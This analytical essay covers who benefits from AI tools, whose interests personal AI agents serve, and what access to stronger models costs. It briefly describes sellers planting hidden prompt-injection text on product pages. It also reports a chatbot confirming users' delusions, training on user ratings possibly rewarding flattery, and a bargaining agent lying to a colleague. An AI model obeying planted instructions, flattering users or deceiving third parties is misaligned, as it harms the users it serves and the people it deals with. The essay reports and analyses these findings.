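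Expertise helps a user judge the advice, though not reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly on their own and 82.6 percent with a language model. The model's wrong answers often persuaded them, especially when it cited a source that they thought supported its answer. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, 34 percent accepted the correction without such a source and 77 percent with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, 92 percent kept their answer without such a source and 35 percent with one. If the sources caused both differences, they help only when cases of the first kind outnumber cases of the second by more than about four to three.

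### Tutoring

The clearest gains for ordinary people come from tutoring. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, over two months in summer 2026. The students answered questions modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, then spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. They then took a second test without help, so their scores reflected what they had learned rather than what the model could do. The 13 AI tutors ranged from expensive recent models such as GPT-5.5 Pro to small open-weight ones.

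Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The researchers counted AI and human tutoring as equivalent because this whole interval lay within their margin of 4.09 points either side of zero. The maths results alone also met the corresponding standard for equivalence, but the verbal results didn't.

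An hour with Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest tutor, used about seven cents of computing, while the researchers put a human tutor at $75 an hour. A student who could never have paid $75 becomes more capable with access to the AI tutor.

Handshake AI, which ran the study, built much of what made the hour productive. Its system gave each AI tutor the student's mistakes from the first test and had it plan a lesson and set practice problems. The researchers also excluded students who made little effort or kept switching browser tabs. An unmotivated student using a chatbot without this setup might learn much less, and a test at the end of one session doesn't measure what students remember a month later.

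*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a smaller trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, using a Google model trained for teaching. Pupils who had the model's help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topics, against 60.7 percent for pupils who had human tutors alone. Both trials support the use of AI tutors, but neither comes close to showing that people learn twice as much from AI tutors as from human ones, as Simo claims.

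### Acting on the advice

A student can use an explanation immediately, but a shopkeeper has to decide whether a suggestion suits the shop and then find the money to try it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers gave a random selection of them an AI business assistant that used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and tracked revenues and profits.

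The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI assistant had no clear effect on entrepreneurs' performance on average. But those who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to follow different suggestions. Stronger entrepreneurs may have been better at recognising good suggestions, or they may have had the cash and customers to make them work. Advertising that would be profitable for a well-stocked shop, for example, can lose money for one with almost no stock. Better AI might help entrepreneurs who struggle to recognise good advice by giving them fewer bad suggestions, but it can't provide the stock a shop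 lacks.

In law, acting on advice also depends on having a valid claim and on what the court allows. The evidence here comes from court records rather than an experiment, so it is weaker on cause and effect. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards.

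*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the share of such cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022. Between 2019 and 2025, however, cases with a self-represented party rose by 62 percent while other cases fell by 3 percent. The rise was largest in suits that involve a lot of drafting, where a chatbot would help most.

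More people are therefore getting into court, and AI is probably part of the reason, but that doesn't mean they do better once there. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in the writing style of complaints from two large categories of case, and found an excess of 13.9 percent among those written without a standard court form. These complaints, which courts dismissed 61 percent of the time, cited more legal authorities and came more often from first-time filers, but won no more often than others. Judging AI use from style will misclassify some complaints.

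AI could help more people win their cases even if the success rate is low. Suppose 100 people file without AI and 10 win. If AI leads another 50 to file and 3 of them win, the success rate falls from 10 to 8.7 percent, but three more people have won. The other 47 have spent time and perhaps court fees on cases they lost, and the court has 50 more cases to read. Nobody yet knows how these benefits and burdens compare. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chatbots improve access to justice, noting that some litigants have succeeded with AI while judges have penalised others for citing invented cases.

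The law also restricts the kind of help people most need. Most American states let non-lawyers give general legal information but not apply the law to a person's situation, and *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* argues that chatbots break these rules when they do the latter. Anthropic's policy has moved the other way. Its 2023 instructions for its Claude models favoured suggesting a lawyer over seeming to give specific legal advice, while its 2026 version compares Claude to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. How much a user can learn about her own case therefore depends on the developer and the state as well as on the model's ability.

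### From more code to more software

AI has gone furthest in programming, and a study of programmers shows how much of a gain in one task reaches the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, but the researchers checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

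The tools came in three generations. The first completed lines as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked on whole tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work, as a multiple of what developers produced without AI.

| Stage of the work | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
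| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think the stages done by people limit releases, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions.

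An elasticity this low sharply limits how much output can grow from additional code alone. Suppose finished software depends equally on code and on human work, with an elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of code grows to 2.8 times its old level and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. Further gains would require AI to take over more of the human stages, which newer agents have started to do.

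The extra software also didn't lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and measured how many people used them by ratings or downloads. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share of new apps didn't reach even a modest audience. The data don't show whether these apps are poor or people need longer to discover them.

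This result casts some doubt on the hope that AI will let anyone start a business. Many more people can now make an app, but customers' attention hasn't grown to match. However, the figures exclude software that people write for themselves or that companies use internally. Someone who builds a tool to organise her mother's medication benefits from it even if nobody else downloads it.

### The capability overhang

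OpenAI attributes much of the capability overhang, AI's unused potential, to shallow use. As evidence, it wrote in January 2026 that the typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power" as the typical user.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) explains that the measurement counts reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. The power user is at the 95th percentile of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and the typical user is at the median. Both pay for the same plan, so price doesn't explain the sevenfold gap between them, although it keeps many people off the plan altogether. OpenAI concludes that people need "agency" as well as access, meaning the ability and incentive to put AI to real use.

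The distinction is sensible, but the figure measures use, not benefit. Someone who asks a confused question ten times may count as a heavier user than a tenant who completes her court form correctly in one short exchange. Most products also have a few customers who use them far more than the median customer does, and people don't usually conclude that the rest are missing out. OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy. It also cites a survey in which workers who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but those workers may have had jobs that suited AI better. In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, heise online objects that the company treats heavier use as higher productivity.

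There is better evidence that an overhang exists. In the medical trial, models working alone were about 60 percentage points better at naming a condition than people using the same models. But longer use wouldn't necessarily have closed that gap, since people who don't know which symptoms matter may still leave them out of a longer conversation.

A person may need more than access to AI, as OpenAI's own example of a power user shows. Mark Jeffrey, a Belgian IT professional with cancer, used ChatGPT to interpret his lab results and understand the rules on reimbursement. He then pursued a treatment that Belgium didn't reimburse, using a prescription from home and a pharmacy across the German border. ChatGPT helped him find this option, but he also needed a doctor willing to prescribe the treatment, a way to pay for it and the health to travel.

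### Handing over judgement

Many people in the medical trial failed to use good advice. Other AI users follow a model's advice so readily that they stop relying on their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

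The researchers define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation isn't disempowered just because they can no longer steer by the stars. Because a person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude models to sort the conversations by severity.

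Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were even rarer. At a hundred million conversations a day, however, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind every day.

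Milder cases were much more common in conversations about personal subjects. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for around 40 percent of use. Some people asked Claude for every line of a romantic exchange and when to send it, then came back for the next instruction. Others suspected that someone was persecuting them, and Claude told them that ordinary coincidences were proof.

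Only some of this potential led to visible harm. The researchers found signs that people had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. A few people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret taking advice don't go back to tell the chatbot. Asking for help with a difficult message can also be a good decision, so the 8 percent figure doesn't mean that 8 percent of people were harmed.

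Users' ratings make the problem harder to fix. Among conversations that people chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Developers train models partly on human preferences, so training for what users like in the moment may produce a model that flatters them. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

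This counts against the argument that people will trust only personal agents that serve them well. It also means that a product can score highly on satisfaction while some of its users lose judgement, an ability that tests of speed and output don't measure.

### Who gains most

Early trials of coding assistants suggested that AI would help beginners catch up. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that developers with an AI tool were more productive, particularly newer and more junior employees. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains in coding activity among less active developers.

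*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026), a broader study, found the reverse. It used a trained classifier to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6 percent, with nearly all of the gain going to experienced programmers. Beginners gained almost nothing measurable, although they had access to AI and used it more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that beginners used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for experienced programmers.

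The estimates run only to the end of 2024, before more capable coding agents came out, so they may not describe programmers today. One plausible reason they differ from the earlier trials is that a junior employee works on tasks someone else has chosen, with colleagues who catch many of the mistakes. A beginner working alone has to choose the task and judge the result, which takes skills that beginners lack.

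The same explanation fits the trials outside programming. People gain most when they already know enough to describe the problem and recognise a good answer, and have the means to act on it. People with less knowledge or fewer means can also gain a lot if something makes up for what they lack, as the AI tutors' planned lessons and practice problems did. Without that support, they may gain nothing or end up worse off, as the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs did. With effects the size of those in Kenya, a weaker business earning $100 a week would drop to about $90 and a stronger one earning $200 would rise to about $230, so the gap between them would grow from $100 to $140.

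Access to AI can widen the gap among its users while narrowing the gap between people who can pay for an expert and people who can't. A wealthy student with a private tutor gains little from an AI tutor that is about as good. A student with no tutor gets the equivalent of an hour's teaching for a few cents and falls less far behind the wealthy student, even if a more able classmate gets more out of the same software.

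On present evidence, an open-ended chatbot is more likely to widen gaps in skill than to close them, because the user has to ask the right question and judge the answer. Services that do some of this work for the user have the best prospects of narrowing those gaps. Providing them is cheaper than hiring a professional for everyone, but requires more than giving everyone an account.

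## Whose interests would a personal AI agent serve?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts over time for one person and can use that person's accounts. It could make many of the choices that people in those trials found hard, but it would also make choices its user never sees. The company that runs the agent has its own interests, as do the sellers, employers and neighbours the agent deals with.

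### An agent that shops for its user

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a washing machine for less than $500, and two machines would suit her. The first costs $400 and is worth $520 to her, so buying it would leave her $120 better off. The second costs $430 and is worth $525 to her, so she would gain $95. Only the second machine's seller pays the agent's provider a commission, which is $30. An agent that serves her would buy the first machine, while one that serves its provider would buy the second, which would earn the provider $30 and leave her $25 worse off than the first would.

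She probably won't notice the loss. The machine works, it cost less than her limit, and she is happier than she was without one. She would have to repeat the search herself to discover the loss, which is the job she gave the agent. Across a million purchases like hers, users would lose $25 million and the provider would earn $30 million.

The provider could favor its partners without telling the agent to cheat anyone. It could tell the agent to prefer partner shops when two products are about equally good, and then decide how close "about equally" has to be. The seller may also try to instruct the agent, for instance by hiding text on a product page that tells any visiting agent to buy. Engineers call this "prompt injection". An agent should clearly ignore such instructions, but it is hard to build one that does.

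Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until 2025, argues in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that the public shouldn't trust an assistant that advertisers can pay to steer people towards their products. He also has a low opinion of charging a monthly fee to turn the promotions off. But the free agent might still be the better deal for people who buy little, provided the steering stays as mild as in the washing machine example. At $10 a month, a subscription costs $120 a year, so the woman would need to make about five such purchases each year before it paid for itself.

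An agent can't just serve its user, because other people have claims on it too. If the woman changes her mind about the machine, she might want her agent to tell the shop that it arrived broken. Austin raises a more serious version of this problem when he asks what an agent should do for people who value bullying or misinformation, or who want a strategy for oppressing a whole community.

### Whose instructions the agent follows

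In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg defines alignment as ensuring that agents share a person's goals and values rather than the company's. He accepts "important legal and safety boundaries" but doesn't list them. By this definition, the agent should buy the $400 machine, and the law would presumably stop it from lying to get a refund. But much of what worries Austin is legal, and the definition gives little guidance there. Zuckerberg also doesn't say whether sellers could pay to influence the free agent he promises to billions of people.

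OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. A "chain of command" gives each rule and instruction a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes, direct physical harm or lawbreaking. Other rules are defaults that people can change. A hard rule requires the model to refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb, but if a user asks the model to make fun of him, his request outranks the default against abuse.

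On ordinary moral disagreements, OpenAI's position is close to Zuckerberg's. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first stressing that the user has to justify the business ethically. OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because the company would then be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

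The Model Spec also covers the washing machine case more directly than Zuckerberg's definition. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. It also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to intentionally compromise objectivity. A ChatGPT shopping agent that kept to these commitments would buy the $400 machine.

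A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on the same model counts as a developer, so it is not bound by the promise about system messages, which covers only OpenAI's own products. A customer could therefore use the same model in two places and get advice that serves different interests, usually without seeing the instructions given to the model in either place.

Anthropic's 2026 instructions for Claude compare the model to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The comparison suggests a demanding standard for a shopping agent, which, like a good friend, would have to disclose any commission it took on a washing machine it recommended.

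Published rules help people tell whether an agent has broken them, but they don't guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI calls its Spec a target, and acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet it and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The Spec also describes the model, not the whole product. If a separate system chose which ten washing machines the model saw, the model could choose impartially from a list that favoured the sellers who paid. OpenAI takes public feedback on the rules, but its own staff approve the final changes, so users can't vote down a rule they object to.

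### Would adoption by billions prove loyalty?

Zuckerberg wrote in the Meta essay that he expects personal agents to be aligned with their users once billions of people use and scrutinise them. The washing machine case is a counterexample. The woman trusts her agent and keeps using it because she can check only part of what it does, and it does that part well. Adoption shows that people prefer having the product to not having it, and they may well be right, but it doesn't show that the product is as good for them as it could be or that it treats them as they think it does.

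Meta's existing products, which billions of people already use, illustrate the difference. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, points to a New Mexico case in which a jury found that Meta had misled users about how safe its platforms were and had helped make the sexual exploitation of young people possible. The company faced a $375 million penalty, and days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm. The products' popularity hadn't revealed or corrected the problem by itself, and doing so took a court with the power to demand evidence.

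People also accept terms they might not choose. Axios reported in August that Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with the service, although it had recently added an incognito mode. The private mode Zuckerberg promises would be a real improvement for anyone who turned it on. It would stop Meta from reading the woman's requests, but it wouldn't by itself stop the agent from favouring certain sellers.

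The best defence of his claim relies on outside testing rather than users' own experience. A consumer group could send an agent a thousand shopping requests and compare its choices with the best products available. If the agent chose sellers that paid commission far more often than price and quality could explain, the group could publish the result and customers could leave. A few good testers would then protect millions of people who never check the agent's choices. For this to work, testers need to know which sellers pay commission, the agent has to treat testers like ordinary customers, and customers need a better agent to switch to.

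### When agents bargain with each other

Even a perfectly loyal agent can serve its user badly if the agent on the other side is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

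The researchers ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one would count. The one that counted used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

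People with the stronger model did better by most objective measures, but their ratings hardly differed.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals (4 is even on a scale of 1 to 7) | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with deals (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher, not statistically significant |

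Someone who sold one item and bought another would have ended up about $5 worse off with Haiku than with Opus, a quarter of the average item's price of about $20. Some gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and letting several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35.

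People's instructions to their agents mattered less than which model the agents ran on. Some people told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who did the same didn't pay less. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects their results. Still, a person with a weak agent may not be able to make up for the weakness by telling it to try harder.

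The survey gives little evidence that people noticed when their agent got them worse deals. After the trading, participants saw their results from all four runs and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. A sample this small could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But these people could compare their results side by side, which a real customer with one agent could not do. 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service. People can evidently like an agent and be willing to pay for it without being able to tell whether it got them a good price.

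The experiment is a pilot with volunteers from one company, which sells both models. Colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls have little reason to exploit each other, so gaps might be larger among strangers or businesses. The price estimates also come from deals that the agents chose to make. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its advantage in haggling.

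Other failures had nothing to do with the agent's strength. One person's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its late reply by claiming it had been busy moving house. That lie was harmless, but an agent could also lie about having a rival offer, and aligning it to its user doesn't protect the third parties it misleads.

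If stronger agents get better prices, a provider can sell one customer an advantage over another. Under Meta's plan to auction extra compute, the side with more money could buy more bargaining power. Zuckerberg thinks an auction would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. Brandtzaeg answers that auctions allocate by purchasing power, not need. The problem is worse in a negotiation, because part of the buyer's gain from extra compute is money the other person loses.

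### Ways to secure an agent's loyalty

Law is one way to make an agent loyal. Lawyers and trustees already have to put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and a legislature could place AI providers under a similar duty, either by requiring them to disclose commissions or by forbidding them to take any. Disclosure might not help the woman with the washing machine, since she would learn nothing about the $400 machine from a notice that her provider "may earn a commission". A ban would remove the incentive, but also $30 of income per sale that may be paying for the free version. Few people would sue over $25, so a regulator or a group lawsuit would have to enforce either rule.

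A duty of loyalty would also have to cover providers that serve both sides. A law firm can't normally represent both parties to a lawsuit, but one AI company could easily run the agents of a buyer and a seller, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Anthropic wrote in April that legal and policy frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf didn't yet exist.

Keeping agents separate from marketplaces and advertising would remove part of the conflict of interest without requiring a general duty of loyalty. A company that earned money only from subscriptions to its agent would have less reason to favour any seller. But it would need marketplaces to let its agent in, and a marketplace with its own agent might block the rival or show it worse offers. The independent company could also start taking commissions once its customers depended on it. Users would be safer if they could take their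 agent's memory and settings to a competitor, because they could then credibly threaten to leave.

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, wants people to own and run the model itself. His *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025) criticizes providers for withdrawing models people rely on and for hiding how those models reason and manage what they remember. He would like to maintain a "Colin model" on his own hardware, trained to know his tastes and reproduce his writing. He suggests that the model might raise the value of his labour instead of replacing it if anyone who wanted to use it had to work with him, though that would require a way to stop people from stealing the model.

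The post is dated June 2025, but Raffel seems to have updated it, since he cites models from 2026. One of them, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, runs at a useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro and scores about as well on one index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model from 2025. He estimates that local models usually trail the best hosted ones by about six months, and he thinks they will soon be good enough for most work. He concedes that local models are still difficult to choose and set up, that people can remove their safeguards more easily, and that they depend on rich companies continuing to give expensive models away. Partly because of that dependence, he wants more public money for such models.

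Running the model at home would stop a provider from changing the agent's loyalties after the download. It wouldn't remove a bias the developer had trained in, and sellers could still plant instructions on their pages. The owner might also lose bargaining strength. Buyers with Haiku paid more than buyers with Opus, by about 12 percent of the average price, while the disloyal agent cost the woman about 6 percent of the price of her washing machine. If both figures held generally, she would do better with a strong, slightly disloyal agent than with a weak, fully loyal one. They may not hold, since most shops don't haggle over washing machines and the gap between local and hosted models may be smaller. But users have reason to care about an agent's strength as well as its loyalty, and a design that secures one can reduce the other.

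Goertzel's point that a balance of power among users doesn't extend to control of the system applies to the hardware it runs on. Shimabukuro quotes him calling a personal superintelligence on Meta's infrastructure, under Meta's licences, "home ownership in a company town". Users could customise their own agents, but Meta would control the infrastructure those agents depend on. Goertzel adds that Zuckerberg says almost nothing about how developers would build a superintelligence's values.

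Meta can reply that it has started releasing open models again, including one small enough for a personal computer, so people don't have to depend on Meta to run their agents. That answers Goertzel only for tasks the small model can handle. Most people would still have to rent computing power to run larger models, and Tech Policy Press notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Competition among the four gives users some protection, but less than owning the hardware would.

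### Decisions that people have to make together

Brandtzaeg thinks that giving everyone a strong and loyal agent would not be enough, because pandemics, climate change and war call for collective judgement and action. Billions of agents could each improve one person's life without making society fairer or more cohesive.

Agents that each serve their own user loyally can leave all of their users worse off. For example, a hundred households share a well, and each can pump extra water worth $5 to itself. This lowers the water level, which costs the group $20, or 20 cents per household. A loyal agent will correctly advise its household to pump, since the household gains $4.80 whatever the others do. But if all hundred follow this advice, each gains $5 and loses $20. Each household ends up $15 worse off than if nobody had pumped, even though no agent made a mistake or betrayed its user.

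Zuckerberg's defenders have a good answer to part of this objection. Negotiating a limit on water use among a hundred households used to take months of meetings, but their agents could draft one overnight, explain it to each household and monitor the water level afterwards. Easier bargaining might let people solve many small collective problems that they now put up with. Zuckerberg's plan also leaves them free to vote or join a union, and he takes democratic institutions as his model for balancing power.

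But the best advice to any single household is still to keep pumping while the other ninety-nine sign. Agents can find a fair limit and might persuade most people to accept it, but enforcing it against a household that refuses takes an authority whose decisions bind people who disagree with them, which better private agents don't provide.

Brandtzaeg also fears that people will lose the habits on which such authorities depend. He calls the shift from networks of people to AI fitted to each user "AI individualism". A neighbour who gives advice may disagree with you or want help in return, but a chatbot makes no such demands. He cites research that links heavier chatbot use with loneliness and less socialising, although lonely people may turn to chatbots more. He also accepts that an agent can be a lifeline for someone who has nobody else to ask. Zuckerberg expects agents to give people more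 time to spend with others, and his own plans recipes that he and his daughter bake together. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the agent does people's chores or replaces their time with others. A provider that earns more when people spend longer with its agent has a reason to prefer the latter.

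## Who can use the strongest models today, and at what price?

An agent's strength can matter to its user as much as its loyalty, and stronger models cost more. In late 2026, most people with an internet connection can use a good language model for free. To use the strongest ones, they need a subscription, money to pay for each token (word fragment) the model reads and writes, or the developer's approval.

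### Levels of access

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access in tiers. ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, run GPT-6 Luna, while more expensive plans got the more capable GPT-6 Sol, as Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*. On 23 November OpenAI began moving the more expensive plans to a version of GPT-6.2 Sol. Free and Go users stayed on Luna, and OpenAI gave no date for their upgrade, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* lists Go at $8 a month in the United States and the next plan, Plus, at $20.

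Anthropic's free plan includes its Sonnet and Haiku models but not the stronger Opus and Fable, according to Anthropic's table of plans. Pro subscribers pay $20 a month in the US and get Opus, but Fable costs extra. Max subscribers pay $100 and can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

| Level | ChatGPT | Claude | US price |
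|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet and Haiku | $0 |
| Standard subscription | Plus: GPT-6.2 Sol for chat, GPT-6.2 Astra for office work and coding | Pro: Opus, with Fable at extra cost | $20 a month |
| Top subscriptions | Pro: an Astra-based model for chat as well, and more use | Max: Fable within weekly limits | From $100 a month |
| Pay per token | GPT-6.2 Astra | Fable 5.2 | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written |

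Two further levels of access have no public price. Security teams can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic withholds from ordinary customers. AI developers also use their own new models before anyone outside the company can try them.

The most expensive subscriptions mainly offer faster responses and higher usage limits. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The $500 plan has the largest allowance and a mode called Ultrafast, which uses up the allowance at eight times the normal rate.

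### When Bill Gates had the same chatbot as everyone else

In 2025, rich people seemed to have much less opportunity to buy better AI than everyone else had. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued in *Power to the people* that language models had reversed the usual order in which technologies spread. Computers and GPS, for example, went from governments or armies to companies and then to individuals. ChatGPT went straight to individuals, and 400 million people were already using it every week.

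Karpathy also thought individuals gained more from AI than organisations did. The models of the time knew a little less than an expert about almost everything. A company already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts, so a model made it somewhat better at what it could already do. Individuals are experts in one field at most, so the same model let them do things they couldn't do before, such as building an app or making sense of a contract. Companies were also slow to change, and had to deal with old software, security rules and regulators. In the earlier contest between a person and a firm, AI as Karpathy described it would add a lot to the person's strength and multiply the firm's only slightly.

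Karpathy's argument also depended on price. Nobody could pay for a better answer, he wrote, so Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. He doubted that this would last. Developers could improve models by making them larger, letting them think for longer, or running many copies and combining the results, all of which cost money. But distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, made good models cheaper. If money could ever buy a "dramatically better" ChatGPT, he expected large organisations to buy more intelligence than individuals could, and rich families to pull away from everyone else. He imagined their children learning from "GPT-8-pro-max-high" and other children from "GPT-6 mini".

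### Can money buy a better chatbot now?

Paying extra can get a user a more capable model for long, independent work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which uses the kind of projects that remote freelancers do. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7 percent. A Pro subscriber who doesn't pay extra for Fable gets Opus 5.5, which is about half as successful at freelance projects.

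The difference is much smaller on other tests. Fable led by less than four points on one programming test. On a test of office work, Fable did better when graders used a checklist, but Opus had a slightly higher Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday work. These are Anthropic's tests of its own products, though it has little reason to understate what its most expensive model can do.

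Free users may be missing more in ordinary conversation than they were in 2025. On OpenAI's internal tests, the GPT-6.2 model that paying users received in November scored 71.7 percent on image understanding, compared with 47.4 percent for GPT-6, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026). It followed especially difficult instructions 78.1 percent of the time, up from 62.5 percent. Free users still have Luna, which is less capable than the GPT-6 Sol that paying users had before, so the gap between free and paid is probably at least this large.

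So Karpathy's condition has been met for people who want an agent to work alone for days, but not for most people with a question. The tenant who needs to fill in a court form can probably manage with a free model. Someone who hopes to run a company alone with a staff of agents would be at a real disadvantage without paying.

Distillation and other savings still limit how long the advantage lasts. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had come out only in September, so a person who waits a couple of months can have much the same ability for far less money. The wait matters little to someone filling in a court form, but it matters more in a contest, because a competitor who always pays for the newest model stays a couple of months ahead.

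### What a full-time agent costs

Suppose an agent reads 20 million tokens a day and writes 2 million. The reading amounts to about 15 million English words, which is plausible because an agent rereads its instructions and documents at almost every step. At the October prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The agent would therefore cost $80 a day for reading and $40 for writing, or $120 in total.

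| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $240 | $7,200 |
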